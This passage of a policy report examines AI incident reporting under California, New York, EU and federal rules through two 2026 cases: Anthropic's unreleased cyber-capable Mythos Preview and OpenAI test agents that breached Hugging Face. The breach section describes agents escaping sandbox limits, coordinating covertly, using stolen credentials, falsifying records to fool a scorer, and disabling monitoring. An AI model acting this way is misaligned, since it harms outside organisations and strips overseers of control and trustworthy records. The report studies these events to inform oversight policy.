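The patchwork of state laws may be less of a burden than critics suggest, partly because the laws closely resemble each other. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center also expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the three states could together set national policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

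The strongest reason to keep the states involved is that the 2023 executive order was revoked. A federal statute would be harder to revoke, but someone would still have to enforce it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and a Secretary who opposed AI regulation could choose someone who would read the reports and do nothing. If the state laws were no longer in force by then, no other office would be receiving reports under its own rules.

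Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would see the same incident reports and risk summaries as the Under Secretary, and they could sue a developer that failed to report. They could not order an assessment or stop a model, and their lawsuit would pause if the US Attorney General brought one over the same violations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which found SB 53 too weak for a national standard, judges the FRONTIER Act an improvement on the June draft but does not endorse it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reports and the ability to investigate them, and says that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". By Arnold's standard, the choice between state and federal recipients matters less than it seems, because neither SB 53 nor the reporting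 section of the FRONTIER Act gives the recipient a clear power to investigate an incident itself.

A compromise would be to make the federal rules a minimum. Developers would send one report to the federal government, the states would receive copies, and each state could still ask for more. Companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, but California could continue its experiment, which has been running for less than a year. Carnegie's researchers hope the experiment will supply evidence for federal policy, which it cannot do if Congress ends it too early.

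## Reporting a dangerous capability before release: Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. There had been no accident to report, and no American law required the company to tell anyone promptly. California's rule on internal use would at most have required Anthropic to include the finding in a confidential quarterly summary. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model either, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Most of what followed therefore depended on the company's judgement.

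### What Anthropic found

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before giving staff wide access. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

With little human steering, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and often worked out how to exploit them. On a standard test with 1,507 tasks, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Anthropic's previous best model. It also solved every challenge Anthropic ran from an older test, so the older test can no longer show whether a newer model is more dangerous.

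Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. An outside tester had the model attack a simulated company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. The model succeeded, which no earlier model had done. The tester concluded that it could attack at least small business networks with weak security, a more modest claim than some of the publicity implied.

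Anthropic also admits that it noticed oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Any report it made in February might have been too reassuring.

### Who learned of it, and when

Most of the dates below come from the system card and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give selected organisations the model for defensive work. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026) reports the March leak.

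| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the model | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | An early version for wide internal use |
| March | The public | Leaked information about the model's development |
| Before 7 April | Government organisations and outside evaluators, including METR and Epoch AI | Access for testing |
| By 7 April | US officials | Discussions about the model's offensive and defensive abilities |
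| Several weeks before 7 April | Many of the partner organisations | Access for defensive work |
| Before 7 April and afterwards | Makers of the affected software | Private reports of individual flaws |
| 7 April | The public, including other developers | The announcement and the system card |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | An extension of the programme to include them |

Anthropic wrote in April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials, but did not say when they began, which agencies took part or what it gave them. It is therefore impossible to calculate how long it took for the government to hear about the finding. It is also unclear whether any official knew of the model before Anthropic's staff started using it.

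Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners, so half the members of the Frontier Model Forum had access to a competitor's most capable model. They received it because they run important software, and the terms limited its use to cybersecurity. OpenAI and Meta were not listed as launch partners, and there is no public record of a warning to either through the Forum. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that its announcement did not name.

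Anthropic had a better reason for keeping the unfixed flaws secret. For many of them it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. It promised to release the details once the software makers had fixed the flaws.

### Repairs, tests and rivals

Anthropic first decided not to release the model to the general public. Its partners could use the model with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would have, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block requests. The company also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

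O'Brien and colleagues proposed an early-warning scheme in which a government office would choose the defenders. Anthropic chose the defenders itself, and it could move quickly because it already had the model and knew many of the companies. But this also meant that one company decided which banks, software firms and countries got help first.

Software makers had already repaired the three flaws Anthropic described in its announcement, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. By June, the roughly 50 first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of what the programme achieved, because a small team of volunteers can receive a hundred valid reports in a week and still need months to fix the flaws.

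Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports. A government relying on these April results would have been out of date within about a month. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed one of its two simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

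The disclosure's effect on rivals is less clear. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies, so OpenAI may have decided independently to limit its release. Three weeks later David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 broadly available and argued that it was about as capable as Mythos. If he was right, defenders had only a few weeks' head start.

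On 7 May OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks, to a small group of vetted teams. Machine Herald (2026) notes that Sam Altman had dismissed Anthropic's restricted approach days earlier. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both companies then had a guarded model for the public and a more permissive one for defenders.

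That arrangement has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the latest version only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

### The White House changes course

Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) say in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* that Mythos Preview also changed the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk. By early May the White House was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release, although Rozenshtein and colleagues saw no clear legal authority to require this.

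The administration postponed a draft executive order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. The director of the NSA would use a classified benchmark to decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

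The length of that period was contentious. The May draft had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both sides had a point, because more time for government testing can leave less time for repairs. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If the government had first had access for a full 30 days, either that access would have had to start at about the time Anthropic's own staff got the model, or the partners would have started their repairs later.

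The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check newly discovered software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse may be at least as useful as the testing, since it deals with the thousands of flaws that such models find.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, one of which the government used ten days later.

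### Two restricted releases

The first restriction came after a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered some of Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

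Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the directive. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, which had damaged the government's trust. The official may have had good grounds for that view, but another developer could not test its model against a standard based on trust.

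Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The government still cut off foreigners' access to the model three days after its release. Early access had given officials information, but there was no agreement on what result would justify stopping the model.

The second restriction came before a general release, when two White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and had not expected such strict limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI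 releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the restrictions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The public does not know which were to the model or its safeguards and which were to the launch plan.

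No public order required OpenAI to comply. But the request came within two weeks of the export controls on its main competitor, so refusing would have been obviously risky. Quartz (2026) points out that a government-approved customer list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

### Did the government prevent releases on unspecified criteria?

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. It asserts that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" but gives no examples.

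The public record does not support "regularly preventing". It shows two cases, both from June: in one the government acted after the release, and in the other it delayed general access by about two weeks. All the models involved later became available again, at least to selected users. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). There may have been other requests that never became public, but ARI does not show any.

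The complaint about criteria is much better founded. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that it was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify for the model. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 fell below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, so the government was evidently using some other test. The NSA's benchmark is classified. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that by the end of August the administration had also missed its own deadline for the voluntary framework and faced demands for transparency from both parties in Congress.

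It is reasonable for the government to keep the exact test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them. But that risk does not explain why the government could not publish what kinds of ability concern it, what evidence it needs, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal.

Both developers accepted some government involvement. Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly every new model, because no company can make its safeguards perfect. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted a limited preview as a short-term step but opposed it as a long-term default, since it keeps useful tools from defenders as well as attackers. Both companies lose money when a release is late, but the predictable rules they asked for would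 also help the public judge the government's decisions.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out how quickly the policy changed. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compares Sacks's praise for the open release of GPT-5.5 with the order that followed about five weeks later. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences.

Part of the problem is that, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes, CAISI evaluates frontier models but cannot restrict them, while the export bureau can restrict them but does not evaluate them. The paper proposes giving CAISI the lead role in evaluation. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Congress should also create a narrow emergency power with written reasons, strict time limits and court review. That would have made the Fable 5 decision easier to challenge and, if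 the danger was real, easier to defend.

### Reports on internal use

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, wants developers to start reporting when their own staff start using a model. In the institute's proposal, Maheshwari and colleagues set out a single standard for risk reports that would satisfy the rules on internal use in California, New York and the EU. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the deployment was safe. It could usually limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. The report would also cover insider threats, such as an employee misusing the model, and the developer would share those details mainly with regulators, in confidence.

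For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due around 24 February. Anthropic already had some of the material for it, because its 24-hour review covered the danger to its own systems, but the public did not see the results until April.

Such a report would first inform the developer's own decisions about whether to give staff the model, how many should have it, and what it may do without supervision. Regulators could then judge whether the safeguards were adequate and ask for better evidence. If the report described strong hacking abilities, a cybersecurity agency could also start planning repairs before outsiders had the model. In California, the proposal would only give officials more time, because the state's emergency office has no power to stop internal use.

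A report written on the first day would probably have been incomplete, because Anthropic learned much of what the model could do by using it. The developer would have to update the report when it found something important.

### Reports on automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research can make later models, including dangerous ones, arrive sooner. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup at two years of progress compressed into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

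The evidence was mixed. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the recent acceleration to discoveries by human researchers. The interviews were its most direct evidence, but it could not publish the details without revealing valuable research. The public therefore has to take the conclusion largely on trust, though Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information.

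ARI proposes that developers give the government this kind of evidence in confidential reports, filed every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The proposal is based on American securities law, which requires companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events quickly. The duty would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

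The reports would focus on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a person examines. Estimates like Anthropic's staff survey would supplement these figures. Developers would also have to show that human review was meaningful. A supervisor's signature would be weak evidence, for example, if the AI system produced more code in an hour than the supervisor could read in a week.

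Officials would use the filings to decide whether to examine a company, whether it was following its own safety policy, and whether federal safety standards needed to change. ARI mainly fears that automated research will advance faster than the government can revise those standards. The filings could also help settle whether automation leads to runaway progress or soon meets other limits. Officials would not normally use them to decide whether a particular model could be released, although the plan includes a separate emergency power that would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

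No developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which removes one reason to play down the figures. Defining a "material change" would be the hardest part. A company could double the computing power it devotes to autonomous research and get little from it, while a small team with a better model made a breakthrough. A fourfold gain in staff productivity would be a strong candidate for a material change, but that figure comes from a survey, the kind of evidence ARI trusts least.

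## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to. The breach led to official investigations in Europe and California, and other developers found similar events in their records. Yet state officials said California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the breach to them.

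The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that stop its public models from attacking real systems, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways around both limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. They took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Agents running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

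### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use a message board and reach the internet | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not realise that agents are communicating |
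| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No person, as far as is known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and stops the attack | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement | The public and other developers, though nobody knows whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity | OpenAI's security team |
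| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Everyone |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach within days of detecting the attack, and OpenAI published two days after its alert. Recognising the problem, however, took about eight weeks from the first signs that OpenAI staff saw in late May. The people who repaired the overloaded service in July did not know what those signs meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. A shorter reporting deadline would not have fixed this, because the time limit starts only when somebody recognises an incident.

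The public heard about the earlier events in stages. OpenAI's first statement did not mention them. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that two employees, speaking at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, traced the breach back to 7 May.

The White House lifted its restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 8 July, the same day the agents set up the message board they used for the attack. There is no public sign that OpenAI had told officials what its staff saw in May, and the leaders of the company's security response had not understood it.

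Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The account was probably useful because it gave OpenAI's investigators a description to compare with their own logs.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August account, however, OpenAI said its own monitoring raised the alarm and it then notified Hugging Face. The two versions are compatible if "informed" includes the public post of 16 July. But if Hugging Face had to contact OpenAI directly, OpenAI's monitoring performed even worse than the company has said.

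### Formal reports and publicity

| Recipient | How it learned | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software through which the agents escaped | Private notice from OpenAI | Worked with OpenAI on a repair |
| AI Office | Notice from OpenAI, though news of the breach was already public by some accounts | Judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No report under SB 53 | Concluded that none was due |
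| California's attorney general | Apparently from public statements | Investigated, issued a subpoena and sued |
| Fifteen states | Public statements | Demanded information from OpenAI |
| Other developers | Public statements | Searched their own records |

Of the decisions by public authorities, only the European investigation clearly involved a formal report. Publicity may have influenced that decision too, since Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the breach from a blog post. The five-day reporting deadline in the EU's Code of Practice would have expired around 25 July.

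Private notices led to technical work. OpenAI contacted the software maker and the owners of other services where its agents had used exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents had used such credentials for four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident alone.

Hugging Face reported the attack to police before anyone knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but what it told them is not public.

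Publicity prompted most of the other government responses. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The White House tracked the incident and members of Congress expressed alarm, the Washington Examiner reports in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Members also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

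Public pressure may also have affected what OpenAI published. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports calls for a fuller explanation three days after the company's first statement. OpenAI promised a technical report that same day, but it had already said it would share more when its investigation was complete.

### Changes at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

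The company also deactivated the research model and paused some training. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, to address its confusion over the early signs.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so a new incident would be a harder test. However, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

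Other developers responded by looking for the same problem and, according to Matias and Zhang, quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Agents at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems. Competitors therefore learned something useful from one company's public admission, and there is no sign that they needed the Frontier Model Forum's private channel to do so.

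The search was voluntary, so it cannot show how common such incidents are. METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers instead. OpenAI later resolved this for Hugging Face by giving it access to a programme for trusted defenders, but future victims could still face the same problem.

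### What the breach lacked under California's law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and the breach came closer to fitting some than others.

- **Model weights:** there is no sign that anyone stole or altered OpenAI's weights, and in any case nobody died or suffered bodily injury.
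- **Catastrophic risk:** the agents' conduct fits the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The damage does not, because it came nowhere near $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- **Loss of control:** OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but this category also requires death or bodily injury. The missing injury is the only thing that kept the breach out.
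- **Deception:** this category needs no harm, so the question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls or monitoring, and whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception category seems to have had less attention than it deserves. METR found that agents did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. METR published this 16 days after Snow's testimony. SB 53 excludes deception only in tests designed to bring it out. KQED reports that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym measures hacking.

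OpenAI would still have had reasonable arguments against reporting. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which is not quite the same as evading OpenAI's monitoring, and small falsifications may not have made a catastrophe materially more likely. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local, without going into such detail, that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

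The requirement for harm was deliberate. A California Legislature analysis of the bill records an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's leaders have since called for the law to be stronger.

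### What a near-miss rule would have changed

A rule covering near misses would almost certainly have required a report. Dropping the condition of death or injury from the loss-of-control category would have been enough. But such a rule would not have brought the news out sooner, because the report would have been due after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. California allows 15 days from discovery, which would have put the deadline in early August, and New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 22 July at the earliest. The report could also have been shorter than OpenAI's blog post.

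The rule would have been more useful for the events before the breach. If the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May had treated this as a near miss, California would have received a report by mid-June, roughly a month before the attack. The state could not have ordered OpenAI to act, but someone at the company would have had to write up the incident, get the report approved and explain why the incident was not serious. The security team might have heard about it in the process.

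This assumes the team would have recognised a near miss, but OpenAI says nobody yet understood what the activity meant. The rule would therefore have to describe events that staff can identify without judging their importance. "An agent gained internet access that its developer had disabled" is much easier to apply than "an event that could have led to a loss of control". NHTSA took the same approach when it defined a car crash as a physical impact.

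A near-miss rule would also help when a developer has not publicly disclosed an incident. Hugging Face had already published an account by the time OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack itself secret. In the German website incident, by contrast, people outside OpenAI learned of the company's involvement months later, from journalists.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, together with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

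The investigation corrected the public record on the agents' motive. OpenAI's first statement described models that were fixated on finding the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had already found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore do little about agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer.

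OpenAI set the terms, though, and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the breach or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the report was good but did not address OpenAI's "organizational failures". A regulator would most want to know about those failures, because decisions that people at OpenAI made or failed to make helped turn the models' behaviour into a breach.

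OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about this.

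The arrangement improved over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to answer questions and provide more complete data after METR pointed out gaps in its drafts. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was less impressed and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse. Both views have merit, since OpenAI gave outsiders more access than any law required but not enough to explain the breach fully.

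### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September brief for GovAI uses the breach as its main example. Some of the brief's recommendations would have made more difference in that case than others.

1. **Make reports of near misses mandatory.** This would have created a duty in California and, with a clear enough definition, might have produced a warning in June.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The whole breach grew out of training and evaluation, so a rule limited to released products would have missed it. In the EU, OpenAI's duty to report was clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was arguably outside the AI Act altogether.
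3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** An investigator with legal powers could have looked at what OpenAI's staff knew in May and why testing resumed in July. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires such an investigation.
4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent is responsible.** Hugging Face did not know for at least five days. Between 13 and 19 July the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research systems, so an early call to the right company might have stopped that too. A label that agents carry with them would probably not have been enough, since these agents used other people's credentials and routed some of their activity through outside services.
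5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** When OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service in July, it cleared the first message board without realising what it was. Some evidence from May survives, because OpenAI has quoted it, but outsiders cannot tell how much is missing. The records would also need protection from the agents, given that some had learned to falsify them.
6. **Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.** OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it, so legal protection would not have made the first disclosure much faster. It might have made the company more willing to let METR study the events of May.
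7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI published a plan and its lessons voluntarily. Nobody had the job of checking the repairs, which METR had agreed to leave out, and the weaknesses in monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in October suggest that somebody should have.

The third and seventh recommendations look most valuable for this case. The public knew about the breach within days, so the main problem was that too few people had the authority to find out why it happened and confirm that it would not happen again.

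### Objections

The most common objection to mandatory near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many trivial reports, and OpenAI's tests show how many there could be. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. If each agent that broke a rule counted as a near miss, this one breach would have produced about 1,200 reports before any that concerned Hugging Face. Models also often cheat on tests in harmless ways, such as by finding an answer on a public website. A workable rule would count connected activity as one event and require a report only when an agent gets past a security control or reaches a system it was not supposed to use. Companies could summarise the rest every quarter.

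Investigations are expensive. The attorney general's office cites 80 known incidents. If investigating each one required $400,000 of computing, as METR's investigation did, the total would be $32 million, excluding staff pay. Developers could easily afford this, but it is four times the annual budget that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their early-warning office. Few people are able to do the work. METR's team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It makes sense to investigate only the worst cases and to charge the developer.

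A third worry is that reports will expose security weaknesses. OpenAI's handling of disclosure after the breach is a fairly good model. It told the software's maker about the flaw first, left the product's name out of its initial statement and added it a week later. A company could likewise send a regulator a confidential report and add the technical details after the flaw is fixed. The regulator would still become an attractive target for hackers, so it should not collect working attack methods it doesn't need.

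Matias and Zhang point out that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. Even with good rules and plenty of money, researchers would have no reliable way to prevent this. They add that there are no standards for analysing an AI incident afterwards. OpenAI's agents falsified only small parts of their records, and METR could detect it, but a more capable model might leave a false account that investigators believed. Investigators should therefore compare the developer's logs with evidence the agents could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own record of more than 17,000 events.

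### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

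State officials had said that no report was due, so California could hardly sue over a missing one. The complaint instead cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are hazards that affect the whole community. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit is the strongest US response to the breach so far, and it relies on laws that are not specific to AI.

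The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. The evidence from May supports part of this argument. OpenAI's best answer may be that its staff did not understand what they saw. That might help against the charge that it acted knowingly, but it hardly defends its oversight.

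The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, including independent ones. It also argues that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta himself called the breach one of "80 known incidents".

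Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. It would be odd if a court had to ignore such public admissions. But other developers with similar incidents in their records can see that OpenAI's disclosures have helped the state build its case, and their lawyers may well advise them to publish less.

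## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and the federal response

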